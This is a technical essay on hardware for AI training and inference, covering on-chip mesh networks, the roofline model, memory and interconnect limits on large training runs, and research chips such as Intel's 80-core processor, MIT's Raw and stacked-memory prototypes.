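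Other layouts have worse problems at this scale. *Energy-Efficient Deflection-based On-chip Networks* (2021) explains that a ring's bisection bandwidth stays the same as cores are added, while its average route grows in proportion to the number of cores. A crossbar gives each core a direct path to every other core. Krishna notes that GPUs use crossbars, but a crossbar's area and power grow with the square of the number of connections.

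The limit of 4/k holds only for random traffic. If each core sends only to the core beside it, every packet crosses one link, and each core can send a packet every cycle on a mesh of any size. If every core sends to the opposite half of the chip, the limit falls to 2/k. How useful a mesh is therefore depends heavily on where a program's data has to go.

Even so, a mesh can have high bisection bandwidth in absolute terms because its wires are short and dense. *Wafer-Scale Fast Fourier Transforms* (2022) calculates 3.5 terabytes per second for a 512-by-512 mesh on a wafer-sized chip. The Summit supercomputer has about 115 terabytes per second, 33 times as much, but is roughly 100 times the size and cost. The wafer still performed comparably to supercomputers on the Fourier transform, which is a hard test because every output depends on every input.

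### The power of the network

Borkar's other objection to his own proposal was that each router in such a network used almost half a watt. A thousand of them would draw about 500 watts, more than his 300-watt budget for the entire die. He estimated that the network on a chip of one-million-transistor cores, with links only four bytes wide, would draw about 150 watts, half the budget. That would power only 300 routers at half a watt each, so he must have expected later routers to use less. He thought switching off idle routers to save power would be difficult or even impractical, because the time they take to wake slows the system.

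A workshop at Stanford University in December 2006 reached a similar result. *Research Challenges for On-Chip Interconnection Networks* (Owens, Dally and colleagues, 2007) describes the group's design for a 2015 chip with 256 cores in a 16-by-16 mesh, joined by 480 links, each 1.25 millimetres long. The example program, data mining, needed a bisection bandwidth of 2 terabytes per second, or about 1,000 gigabits per second for each of the 16 links across the middle. At 0.25 milliwatts per gigabit per second per millimetre, running every link at that rate would take 150 watts, against a budget of 10. Even if the links were busy only a quarter of the time, they would need almost four times their budget. The routers' buffers, which hold packets on the way, would take another 70 watts, also against a budget of 10.

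Borkar disagreed, arguing at the same workshop that most of the power went to router logic and that a chip should therefore do without routers. In *Networks for Multi-core Chip*, he proposed wide shared buses instead, on which one core sends and all the others can listen. His examples stopped at 64 cores, however, and a bus that carries one message at a time is poorly suited to thousands of cores.

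Better manufacturing has since reduced the energy of each hop. Colagrande, Leone and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight High-Throughput Collective-Capable NoC for Large-Scale ML Accelerators*, simulated a 7-nanometre design in detail and found that a hop takes 1.1 picojoules per byte, or about 0.14 per bit. The workshop's figure works out to 0.31 per bit for the wire alone. A trip between two randomly chosen tiles in a mesh of 1,024 such tiles would still take about 2.9 picojoules per bit on average, close to the lowest estimate for reading a bit from HBM4.

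### The case for a few tens of cores

*Power Scaling* (Hardavellas, Ferdman and colleagues, 2010) concluded that chips would not grow beyond a few tens of cores. Its model searched for the fastest combination of cores, cache, voltage and clock speed on a 310-square-millimetre die, within limits on power and off-chip bandwidth from the ITRS. The programs were databases and a web server, and in most of the analysis 99% of the work was parallel.

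At the 20-nanometre generation, due in 2017, the die had room for 180 general-purpose cores but could power only about 32 if all its transistors were the fast kind. Slower transistors that leak less current raised the best number to 88. The best design using small cores made for embedded devices had 176, but it was 13% slower than the chip with 88 larger cores, and its network drew 68% more power.

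Stacking eight layers of memory on the processor as a large cache removed the bandwidth limit in most cases. The best designs then had two to three times as many cores, but the general-purpose and embedded chips became less than 35% faster, and the network became the largest user of power.

The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Both found room for about a thousand of the smallest cores on a die, let designers lower the voltage to save power, and expected the network to use much of the remaining power. They differed mainly in the workloads they considered. Borkar counted total throughput across many programs, whereas Hardavellas and colleagues sought the best speed for a workload that was 1% serial. In their model, the embedded cores overtook the larger ones once 99.6% of the work was parallel.

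The other deciding assumption was about memory traffic. Databases and web servers access scattered memory locations and find only some of the data they need in the cache, so each added core increases off-chip traffic. A program that uses each number many times before discarding it would reach the bandwidth limit only with many more cores.

Hardavellas and colleagues also worked out the exception by modelling ideal specialised cores, which were seven times as fast as a general-purpose core running one thread and needed 1/140 of the power. With stacked memory and a perfectly parallel program, the best chip devoted most of its area to these cores. A chip that does little except multiply matrices comes close to that case. The model also used the power limit of an air-cooled chip, and liquid-cooled AI processors now draw far more.

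For ordinary processors, the pessimists were right to emphasise power consumption. Hill and Marty wrote in 2017 that they had underestimated what would happen once smaller transistors stopped using proportionally less power. They had also underestimated the spread of specialised accelerators.

### Why matrix multiplication suits a grid

Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying matrices. Suppose a k-by-k mesh of cores multiplies two n-by-n matrices. Each core holds one square tile of each matrix, with n/k numbers on a side, and computes the matching tile of the result.

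A method Lynn Cannon published in 1969 does this in k steps. In each step, a core multiplies its two tiles and adds the product to its part of the result. It then passes one tile to the next core in its row and the other to the next core in its column. Each core does 2(n/k)³ operations and sends 2(n/k)² numbers per step, or n/k operations for every number sent. With matrices of 8,192 rows and columns on a 32-by-32 mesh, that is 256 operations per number.

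This escapes most of the earlier objections:

- Every core has the same amount of work and finishes at the same time, so there is almost no serial part for Amdahl's law to act on.
- Each link across the middle carries one tile per step, whatever the size of the mesh. If the matrices grow in step with the mesh, the ratio of arithmetic to communication stays the same.
- If the matrices fit in the cores' memories, only 3n² numbers have to enter or leave the chip for 2n³ operations, which keeps off-chip traffic low.

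The network also uses little of the power. Based on energy figures from Colagrande and colleagues, the hops account for about 4% of the energy used in multiplying matrices of 64-bit numbers on a 16-by-16 mesh, and all data movement accounts for about 11%. These shares would be higher for the shorter numbers common in AI, because shortening a number saves more energy in multiplying it than in moving it.

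In Cannon's method, the last core in a row of the mesh has no next core, so it must send its tile all the way back to the first. *WaferLLM* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by assigning the tiles in an interleaved order, like a loop of string pressed flat, so that no tile travels more than two links. In tests on Cerebras's WSE-2, a wafer-sized chip with 850,000 cores, this method kept more than 70% efficiency near the hardware's limit. Cannon's method and SUMMA, which broadcasts tiles along whole rows and columns, both fell below 50% on 720 by 720 cores.

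The tiles must not become too small. Spreading a matrix with about 2,000 rows over 720 rows of cores leaves fewer than three numbers on each side of a tile, and in the WSE-2 tests, adding cores at that point brought little benefit. With about 8,000 rows, each tile has 11 numbers on a side, and the arithmetic took long enough to hide the communication completely.

To help with broadcasting, Colagrande and colleagues designed routers that copy a packet to several destinations at once. They calculate that with these routers, SUMMA remains limited by arithmetic up to a mesh of 256 by 256 tiles, each with eight computing cores, whereas without them communication becomes the limit at 16 by 16. They simulated the communication only on a 4-by-4 mesh and used formulas for the larger ones.

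A GPU can be the better choice even for work that fits a mesh well. On large matrices, the WSE-2 was up to 8.3 times as fast as one Nvidia A100, a much smaller chip of the same manufacturing generation, but it used three to four times as much energy for the same work. Mesh programmers must also plan every movement of data that a GPU's cache would handle automatically. *Design in Tiles* (2025) notes that the best plan depends so strongly on the hardware that retuning it by hand is impractical.

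### Operations that involve the whole chip

Some steps in a neural network add up values held on many cores. Softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities, divides each score's exponential by the sum of them all. Normalisation, which keeps values within a steady range, needs a similar sum. The cores exchange little data for these sums, but the data has to travel from one end of a row to the other and back, so the overhead is mainly delay.

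Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change each weight. It multiplies by transposed matrices, whose rows and columns have been swapped. On a mesh, transposing a matrix sends data from one corner to the opposite one. For inference, He and colleagues avoid transposition with a variant of their method that moves only one of the matrices and then adds up partial results along each row. The same approach should work in training, though it requires more sums in place of the transposition. Chips that split the training examples among groups of cores must also add up the weight changes from every group.

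Cores must also sometimes wait for one another. In the simplest scheme, each core adds 1 to a shared counter when it is ready. Colagrande and colleagues found that this takes 3.3 cycles for each additional tile, or 1.3 if the routers combine the messages on the way. At these rates, 1,024 tiles would need about 3,400 cycles, or 1,300 with combined messages. Their routers can also sum data in transit using the tiles' arithmetic units, which made a matrix multiplication that ends in a chip-wide sum up to 2.4 times as fast.

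Mixture-of-experts models have a harder traffic pattern because they send each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks, which may be anywhere on the chip. If the choices are evenly spread, this resembles the random traffic in the table, and each core on a 1,024-core mesh can send only one packet every eight cycles. For clusters, *HammingMesh* (2022) proposes joining many small meshes through a separate network. Each processor's share of the bisection bandwidth then depends on the size of the small meshes and stays the same as the cluster grows.

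Whole models therefore gain less from extra cores than one might expect from matrix multiplication alone. On the WSE-2, going from 480 by 480 to 720 by 720 cores is a 2.25-fold increase. In prefill, which resembles the forward half of training, this made Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters only 1.4 times faster than before. For Qwen2, which has 72 billion parameters and larger matrices, He and colleagues estimated a speedup of 1.6 times by scaling up from some of its layers. Decoding has much less arithmetic to divide among the cores, and Llama 3 slowed from 2,700 to 2,243 tokens per second when the mesh grew from 420 by 420 to 660 by 660.

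## How memory and interconnect limit the training of large models

Arithmetic, memory and the links between chips can each limit the speed of training. The limiting factor depends on the stage of training and the number of chips the run uses.

### The roofline test

Google DeepMind engineers explain the standard test for whether arithmetic or memory limits a program's speed in *All About Rooflines*, part of How To Scale Your Model. The time for arithmetic is the number of operations divided by the chip's speed, and the time for data transfers is the number of bytes divided by the bandwidth. A chip can usually do both at once, so the slower one sets the running time. Memory is the slower one when the program's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs per byte transferred, is below the chip's ratio of speed to bandwidth. A graph of maximum speed against intensity slopes upward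 and then levels off, which is why it is called a "roofline".

Nvidia lists a memory bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second for each Rubin GPU and a peak of 4,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 208 operations per byte. The bandwidth was 22 terabytes per second at the launch in January 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*, and Yoon and colleagues used that figure. *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) reported at the end of October that Nvidia had lowered the bandwidth.

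Multiplying the data for B tokens by a matrix of D × F weights takes 2BDF operations. A 16-bit number takes two bytes, so the chip must move 2(BD + DF + BF) bytes, and the intensity in operations per byte is:

BDF / (BD + DF + BF)

This is close to B when B is much smaller than D and F.

In pre-training, a model learns to predict each token of text that already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens with each weight it fetches. With 16,384 tokens and a matrix of 8,192 by 32,768 weights, the chip performs 4,681 operations per byte moved to or from memory, over 22 times what Rubin needs to keep its arithmetic units busy. The arithmetic takes 2.2 milliseconds and the memory transfers take 0.1 milliseconds.

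Decoding for one user takes only two operations for each two-byte weight, so the intensity is about 1.

| Number format | Rubin's peak (trillion operations/s) | Operations per byte needed to reach it | Training example | One token at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 4,000 | 208 | 4,681 | 1 |
| 8-bit | 17,500 | 911 | 9,362 | 2 |
| 4-bit | 35,000 | 1,823 | 18,725 | 4 |

Pre-training passes the test comfortably in every format, and the cut in Rubin's bandwidth would not slow this multiplication. Nvidia projects that training a large mixture-of-experts model will take a quarter as many Rubin GPUs as previous-generation GPUs. This fourfold reduction is close to the 3.5-fold increase in 4-bit training speed that Tom's Hardware reported, as expected if arithmetic is the main limit.

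Mixture-of-experts models can still run into the memory limit. If a layer has 64 experts and each token goes to one of them, 16,384 tokens leave only 256 per expert. The 8-bit intensity falls to 493, about half of what Rubin needs. Developers can raise it again by placing the experts on different chips, so that each expert receives tokens from many chips, but this adds network traffic.

### Generating text

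A model with 200 billion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers fills 200 of a Rubin GPU's 288 gigabytes of memory. To generate a token, the chip must read all 200 gigabytes, which takes 10.4 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes 0.02 milliseconds. One user can therefore get at most 96 tokens per second. At the original memory bandwidth, the maximum would have been 110.

Serving many users together increases the amount of arithmetic a chip does for each byte it reads from memory. With 8-bit numbers, Rubin would need about 456 simultaneous requests to keep its arithmetic units busy, compared with about 300 for the older H100.

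Each request has its own key-value cache, a record of the text so far that the model reads for every new token. How To Scale Your Model includes an exercise in which every item in a batch has its own matrix. With 8-bit values, the arithmetic intensity then stays at about 2 operations per byte however large the batch is, and reading the caches is much the same.

The caches take up memory too. If each one in the example takes a gigabyte, only 88 fit beside the weights. Reading the full memory takes 15 milliseconds per step and the arithmetic for 88 tokens takes 2 milliseconds, so the chip runs at about 13% of its peak. Caches can be far larger. *MemExplorer* reports more than 50 gigabytes for some models working as agents.

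Some companies now use separate hardware for generation. According to *MemExplorer*, Nvidia pairs Rubin GPUs with a set of Groq 3 LPX processors that has 128 gigabytes of on-chip memory and a memory bandwidth of 40,000 terabytes per second. That is 29 times the bandwidth of a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, with less than a hundredth of the capacity.

### Why reinforcement learning needs bandwidth

Reinforcement learning usually follows pre-training and makes generation part of training. The model writes answers to assigned tasks, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely.

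Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. For the 200-billion-parameter model, training takes 0.07 milliseconds per token at Rubin's full 8-bit speed. Generating 88 answers at once takes 15 milliseconds per step, or 0.17 milliseconds per token. Generation takes 2.5 times as long as training on the same text, even though it takes a third of the arithmetic. Doubling the memory bandwidth would cut the combined time for generation and training by about 36%.

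The share depends on the job. Smaller caches reduce it, and discarding many of the answers before training increases it. Ma and Patterson point out that generation has no strict time limit when no user is waiting, so developers can make batches as large as the memory for the caches allows. Memory capacity then matters as well as bandwidth.

Long answers also delay training, and using more chips to generate other answers in parallel does not remove the delay. At 15 milliseconds per token, a 50,000-token answer takes twelve and a half minutes. Developers can split the model over several chips to read the weights faster, but the chips must then exchange many small messages, for which Ma and Patterson consider network latency more important than bandwidth. Developers can also start the next update before the slowest answers finish, but this means training on answers from a slightly outdated model.

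### How much memory training takes

Training has to store more than the weights. In a common arrangement, each parameter takes 16 bytes:

- two for the weight
- two for the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to make
- four for a more precise copy of the weight
- eight for two running averages that the optimizer, the rule that updates the weights, relies on

Training a model with a trillion parameters takes 16 terabytes of memory, not counting activations, the intermediate results that the chips keep for the backward pass. That would fill 56 Rubin GPUs or 200 of the older A100s with 80 gigabytes each. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs has 20.7 terabytes, which leaves 4.7 terabytes for activations.

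Developers usually train several copies of a model in parallel on different data. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes how the copies can divide the optimizer's data instead of each storing all of it. With many copies, each needs little more than the four bytes per parameter that weights and gradients take up. For a trillion parameters, that is the memory of about 14 Rubin GPUs.

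Training a large model takes many more chips for the arithmetic than for the memory. A common rule, from the Chinchilla study of 2022, is to train on 20 tokens per parameter. Under that rule, training a trillion-parameter dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP). Finishing in three months at 40% of peak 8-bit speed would take about 2,200 Rubin GPUs. A model ten times as large needs ten times the memory but a hundred times the arithmetic, because it also trains on ten times as many tokens.

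Memory capacity therefore seldom prevents developers from training a large dense model, though it affects how finely they must divide it. Mixture-of-experts models need more memory for the same arithmetic, because every expert must be stored while each token uses only a few. Chips can also have too little memory to be practical. Ma and Patterson recount that Cerebras and Groq first used only on-chip memory but had to add external DRAM when language models outgrew it.

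### Dividing a run among chips

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled four ways to divide the work:

- **Data parallelism** gives each group of chips a copy of the model and a share of the batch, the set of tokens processed between two updates. The groups add up their gradients after each batch.
- **Tensor parallelism** splits each matrix among chips, which must combine their results after every one or two multiplications.
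- **Pipeline parallelism** places different layers on different chips.
- **Expert parallelism** places different experts on different chips.

In a simple pipeline, later chips are idle until the first results reach them. With eight stages and a batch cut into eight pieces, each chip is idle 47% of the time. Cutting the batch into 64 pieces reduces this to 10%, but each fetched weight is used for fewer tokens, so arithmetic intensity falls. Newer schedules can remove the idle time, though they also need many pieces.

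The roofline test also applies to links between chips. Suppose two Rubin GPUs split a 16-bit multiplication along the D dimension and exchange their partial sums. The arithmetic takes longer than the exchange only if D exceeds twice the chip's speed divided by the link's one-way bandwidth. Each GPU has 3 terabytes per second over NVLink, the fast connection within the rack, and 0.45 terabytes per second over the network between racks. If half of that bandwidth is available in each direction, D must exceed about 5,300 within a rack and 35,600 between racks. Large models are typically around 10,000 wide, so developers keep tensor parallelism inside the rack.

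### Where larger runs lose efficiency

Training a model ten times as large on ten times as many tokens takes 100 times as much arithmetic, so finishing in the same time takes 100 times as many chips. If the batch size stays the same, each update involves only ten times as much arithmetic, so each chip does a tenth as much work between exchanges of data with other chips. If training keeps scaling this way, the exchanges eventually take longer than the arithmetic.

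To find the limit of efficient training, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wrote a program that searched for the smallest cluster able to finish a given run in three months and the fastest way to divide the work. They defined the limit as the size at which utilization, the share of peak arithmetic used, falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. The program accounted for delays and for several levels of memory and network. It ignored hardware failures and assumed that tokens spread evenly over experts, so real clusters should do somewhat worse.

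| Hardware | Dense models (FLOP) | Mixture-of-experts models (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 3 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| A100 | 3 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| H100 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| H100, a tenth of the latency | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| H100, NVLink speed everywhere | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| H100, both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |

The H100's limit for dense models was about 400 times the size of the largest known run at the time. It is lower than the A100's, even though the H100 is the faster chip, because arithmetic speed had grown more than bandwidth. Their formulas imply that, as long as the weights stay in HBM and bandwidth is the constraint, the largest efficient run is proportional to:

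(network bandwidth)⁴ × (memory bandwidth)² / (arithmetic speed)⁴

Between the A100 and H100 systems, arithmetic speed rose 3.2-fold, network bandwidth doubled and memory bandwidth rose 2.2-fold. Together these changes lower the limit by about a quarter. The limit depends on high powers of its inputs, so small errors in them matter, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider their estimates accurate only to within a factor of ten or a hundred.

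Developers can still train beyond this limit at a higher cost. Utilization then falls roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of GPUs, so eight times as many GPUs do four to five times as much work.

### The latency limit

Latency sets a harder limit because some steps must happen in order. In the simplified model, each layer needs two matrix multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, so a model with 100 layers needs 400 in sequence for every update. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allowed nine microseconds for each. They found that even a tiny multiplication takes an A100 at least 4.5 microseconds, and communication between chips adds a similar delay.

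An update then takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, which allows about 2.2 billion updates in three months. At four million tokens per update, that is 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens, enough to train a model with 430 trillion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. The training takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, and under these assumptions adding GPUs would not allow a larger run in the same time. A run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP over the same three months has 2.4 seconds for each update, so latency hardly matters at that size.

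Keeping all the chips busy requires a schedule that takes three times as long per update. Latency therefore begins to reduce efficiency at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, a ninth of the absolute limit. Cutting latency tenfold would raise both limits a hundredfold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that anything like current technology could reduce it further, since the delay would then be only a few times that of reading DRAM. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* reports that latency had improved more slowly since 2017 than the other hardware measures it considers.

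### Larger batches and larger racks

Larger batches relax both limits, because each update contains more work and a run needs fewer updates. Doubling the batch, or halving the number of layers, quadruples the largest possible run. But a batch mainly averages out noise in the gradient, and beyond a certain size, called the critical batch size, adding tokens improves each update very little.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute, so a thousandfold larger run can use a batch about three times as large. Researchers at DeepSeek had found growth closer to the cube root, which would allow a batch ten times as large and raise the limit of efficient training on H100s to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Using a law that Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, Epoch AI found a limit of about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. All of these laws come from runs far smaller than 10²⁸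 FLOP, so the choice between them adds more uncertainty than most hardware forecasts do.

The H100 clusters in the baseline had eight GPUs on each NVLink network, while a Rubin rack has 72. Putting Nvidia's figures for Rubin into the 2024 formulas, with the same batch and number of layers, gives a bandwidth limit of about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP for 16-bit training. Latency starts to matter at a smaller scale, which lowers the limit for efficient training to 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, about 150 times the limit for the H100.

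Much of that gain disappears if developers use Rubin's faster 8-bit arithmetic but still store and exchange results as 16-bit numbers. The limit is then about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, lower than it would have been with the bandwidth Nvidia first announced. PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* lists a cut in NVLink bandwidth from 3.6 to 3 terabytes per second per GPU, alongside the cut in memory bandwidth. Because of the high powers in the formula, these cuts of 17% and 13% lower the 8-bit limit by more than 60%.

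### What a roadmap must get right

For pre-training, the number of chips and their arithmetic speed matter most. A run of 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP would take about 590,000 Rubin GPUs running at full 8-bit speed for three months. That is eight months of shipments at the 72,000 GPUs a month reported in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026). A run large enough for latency to matter would take about 22 million GPUs, or 25 years of shipments at that rate. Supply will therefore probably limit runs long before latency does, unless production grows enormously or large batches prove much less useful than developers expect.

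A roadmap that lists arithmetic speeds must also list the number format for each, since Rubin is more than four times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Once a training run reaches about 10²⁸ FLOP, the bandwidth between chips matters at least as much as arithmetic speed, and projections of memory layers or cores on a die don't include that bandwidth.

Stacked memory matters most for reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models. A forecast of stack height helps estimate how many answers a chip can generate at once. Estimating how fast the chip generates them also requires projections of each stack's bandwidth and the number of stacks beside each processor.

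## What research chips demonstrated

Several laboratories have built chips to test the ideas behind meshes and stacked memory. With a working chip, engineers can confirm that the design runs and measure how much power it uses. They learn little about yield, price or demand, because a laboratory orders a small batch, keeps the chips that work and has no customers.

### Intel's 80-core processor

Intel presented its Teraflops Research Chip in February 2007. The chip had 80 tiles in an 8-by-10 mesh on a 275-square-millimetre die, and Intel (2007) said from the start that it would not sell the chip. Hoskote and colleagues chose the number of cores to fit a die of about 300 square millimetres and a target of 10 billion operations per second per watt.

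Each tile can do four floating-point operations per clock cycle, so the chip reaches a peak of one teraflop, or a trillion operations per second, at 3.16 GHz. Intel's announcement gave the power for a teraflop as 62 watts, while its engineers usually gave 97. Held's *Beyond Multi-core* lists both figures. A teraflop was the chip's theoretical peak at 62 watts. An actual program ran at only 73% of peak speed, so it needed a faster clock, and 97 watts, to reach a teraflop.

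Intel's programmers wrote four small programs by hand in the chip's own instructions and ran them at 4.27 GHz:

| Program | Tiles used | Teraflops | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat spreading across a grid | 80 | 1.00 | 73% |
| Multiplying 100-by-100 matrices | 80 | 0.51 | 38% |
| Weighted sums in a spreadsheet | 80 | 0.45 | 33% |
| Two-dimensional Fourier transform | 64 | 0.02 | 3% |

In the heat program, each tile exchanges data only with its neighbours, whereas the Fourier transform needs data from all over the chip. The transform was also tiny, with only about 3,000 operations per tile to offset the delays.

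Matrix multiplication should also suit a mesh, but the tiles had very little memory. Each had 2 kilobytes for data, or 160 kilobytes across the whole chip, and three 100-by-100 matrices take up 120 kilobytes. Held also lists limited data ports among the chip's weaknesses for software. The limited ports may explain the low score, since every multiplication needs two numbers from memory or from a neighbouring tile.

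### What the network cost

Each link on the mesh is four bytes wide, so at 4 GHz it carries 16 gigabytes per second in each direction. Eight links cross the middle of the mesh, so the bisection bandwidth, counting both directions, is 8 × 16 × 2 = 256 gigabytes per second, or about the 2 terabits per second that Intel's engineers quote. Hoskote and colleagues give 320 gigabytes per second because they assume a 5 GHz clock.

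The network used far more power than its designers wanted. *Lessons Learned from the 80-core Tera-scale Research Processor* (Dighe, Vangal and colleagues, 2009) reports that the routers and links used 28% of each tile's power, against a goal of less than 10% for future chips. The two arithmetic engines together used 36%.

Most of the network's power went into the routers. In the breakdown by Hoskote and colleagues, clocking accounts for a third of the network's power and the links for 17%, which is about 5% of the tile's total. This supports Borkar's argument, against the Stanford workshop, that router logic was the main problem. But the workshop's design carried about eight times as much data across the middle, so its wires would have taken a larger share of the network's power.

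Switching off idle parts worked better than Borkar had feared. Turning off all five of a router's ports cut its power from 924 milliwatts to 126.

The chip's results also supported his case for running many cores slowly. At its most efficient, it did 394 billion operations per second on about 20 watts. At 1.33 trillion operations per second, it drew 230 watts, so 3.4 times the speed took 11 times the power.

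Dighe and colleagues suggested that two or more cores could share each router. Intel's next mesh chip did this, with 48 cores that could run ordinary Intel software. According to *A 48-Core Single Cloud Computer* (Howard, 2010), the mesh had nearly the same bisection bandwidth as its predecessor and used 6 to 12 watts on average, or 5 to 10% of the chip's 125-watt limit. The network's share of power fell partly because the cores were larger and drew more power themselves.

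Repeating one self-contained tile reduced the design work. Intel's engineers needed fewer than 400 person-months, with about half the team and half the time they would have expected, and the first chips back from the factory worked. A company could therefore build a mesh without an enormous design effort, but it still needed software that could use it.

Software was the obvious obstacle to selling the 80-core chip. Its cores could not run existing Intel programs, and programmers had to write explicit code for every message between tiles. *Intel Enters Tera-scale Era* (Ferguson, 2007) quoted the analyst Roger Kay, who thought it was hard enough to know what to do with four cores.

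Graphics processors were the other obstacle. In June 2008, sixteen months after Intel's presentation, AMD began selling the Radeon HD 4850, a graphics card with a peak of one teraflop, for about $200. The card had fast external memory, and many people wanted it for games. A mesh chip with the same peak speed would have had to compete with that price.

### The stacked memory planned for the chip

Intel planned to solve the memory shortage by stacking. In September 2006, it described a 20-megabyte memory die bonded to the processor, with a bandwidth of more than a terabyte per second (Intel, 2006). The die used static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast but bulky kind found in caches. It would have given each core 256 kilobytes, 128 times the core's own data memory, and made room for matrices with about 1,300 rows.

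Held described the stack as work in progress, with 3,200 TSVs, or 40 for each of the chip's 80 cores. That is enough to give each core a four-byte connection, and at 3.16 GHz the 80 connections would together carry about one terabyte per second. At its one-teraflop peak, the chip would have had one byte of bandwidth per operation, compared with one byte per 208 operations on 16-bit numbers for Nvidia's Rubin.

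Reports from the time differ on where the memory would go. Shimpi (2007) wrote in *The Era of Tera* that Intel would mount it below the processor because of heat, while Ferguson wrote that it would go on top for the same reason. Borkar's own design had it underneath.

The chip that Intel measured in 2007 had no stacked memory. In June 2009, *3D integration for energy efficient system design* (Borkar, 2009) cited a teraflop prototype with stacked SRAM as a demonstration of better energy efficiency. Later that year, Dighe and colleagues, including Borkar, left the stack out of their account of the project's lessons. The prototype is therefore reasonable evidence that Intel joined the two dies, but weak evidence that the stack reached the promised terabyte per second.

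Intel then turned to stacked DRAM that sits outside the processor. Its technology chief, Justin Rattner, had presented the SRAM stack in 2006. *Intel and Micron Develop Hybrid Memory Cube, Stacked DRAM is Coming* (Shimpi, 2011) reports that Rattner demonstrated the new memory, developed with Micron, in September 2011.

### From MIT's Raw to a product

The mesh first reached the market through a university project. *Tiled Multicore Processors* describes Raw, a 16-tile chip that Agarwal's group at MIT built and presented in October 2002. It ran at 425 MHz and drew 18 watts on one test program. Agarwal then co-founded Tilera, which introduced the 64-core TILE64 in 2007.

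Raw was an attempt to let software do work that processors usually do in hardware. Its compiler split a single program across the tiles and planned the route of each intermediate result, and switches in the tiles followed that plan. A second network handled traffic that a compiler can't predict, such as requests for data missing from a cache.

This worked well when the compiler could tell in advance which memory locations a program would use, and less well otherwise. The group also got software to manage the instruction caches, but Agarwal would not do it again, because this secondary idea had put the main project at risk. Tilera used a hardware cache instead. Tilera also let each core start three operations per cycle, because Raw's limit of one had probably made the cores too simple.

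Agarwal gives several reasons for building a chip even though simulation is cheaper. Simulating large data sets was extremely slow even on 100 servers, and the simulator became accurate only once the hardware design was precisely defined. Compiler and operating-system researchers would not commit to a machine that nobody seriously intended to build. He also advises against trying to commercialise a design without a working prototype.

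The TILE64 avoided much of the software problem by running Linux and programs in ordinary C. Its 64 tiles, not counting the rest of the chip, used 12 watts while encoding video. It could also run an open-source program that inspected 10 gigabits of network traffic per second for attacks. Both jobs consist of many separate streams, so the cores seldom have to wait for one another.

Memory bandwidth was much scarcer than bandwidth between cores. The TILE64 could move 250 gigabytes per second across the middle of its mesh but only 25 to and from main memory. At 750 MHz it could do 144 billion 32-bit operations per second, so a program had to do about six operations on each byte it fetched to keep the cores busy. Agarwal puts the energy of passing a word to the next tile at 5 picojoules and that of a DRAM access at 500. Even the longest trip on an 8-by-8 mesh, 14 links, would use only 70 picojoules.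 Programs could therefore save both energy and memory bandwidth by keeping data on the chip, if it fitted into the 5 megabytes of cache.

Raw led to Tilera's product line, which served a narrow market. Tilera left out floating-point hardware because its customers in networking and video did not need it, and this made the chip a poor candidate for scientific computing or for training neural networks. Later Tilera chips stayed mostly in networking, and EZchip, a maker of network processors, bought the company in 2014.

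### Cores bonded to memory

In 2012 two American university groups presented chips with a layer of processor cores bonded to a layer of memory. Both used 130-nanometre manufacturing, then about a decade old, and a stacking process from the company Tezzaron.

Georgia Tech's 3D-MAPS, built with partners in Korea, had 64 cores on one die and 4 kilobytes of SRAM for each core on the other. If every core fetches four bytes per cycle at 277 MHz, the maximum bandwidth is 70.9 gigabytes per second. Choi, Loh and colleagues measured up to 63.8 gigabytes per second in a running program, 90% of that maximum, while the chip drew about 4 watts. The whole chip, including the cores, used about 8 picojoules per bit read or written. The measurement confirms that short vertical connections can deliver nearly all their calculated bandwidth. It does not cover DRAM, which has delays of its own, and the stack's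 256 kilobytes of memory were enough only for small problems.

The University of Michigan's Centip3De, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, was a more ambitious design. It had seven layers: two of cores, two of cache and three of DRAM, with 128 cores and 256 megabytes of memory in total. The Michigan group tested a two-layer version, with 64 cores on one layer, cache on the other and no DRAM. The four-layer and seven-layer versions had not yet come back from manufacturing when the group published its results.

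To limit heat, Centip3De ran its transistors just above the voltage at which they switch on. In the most efficient mode, its cores ran at 10 MHz, and each group of four shared a cache running at 40 MHz. Liu, Wieckowski and colleagues measured energy efficiency more than three times that of the same chip at full voltage. For the serial parts of a program, the chip could shut down three cores in a group and run the fourth at 80 MHz.

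The tests also revealed the kind of design error that is hard to find without building the chip. The designers had worried that TSVs would deliver the clock signal at slightly different times in different places, so they added adjustable delay circuits. The differences turned out to be small, but simulations suggested that the delay circuits took 30 to 60% of the power. The group estimated that removing most of that waste would have raised the measured efficiency about 2.5 times.

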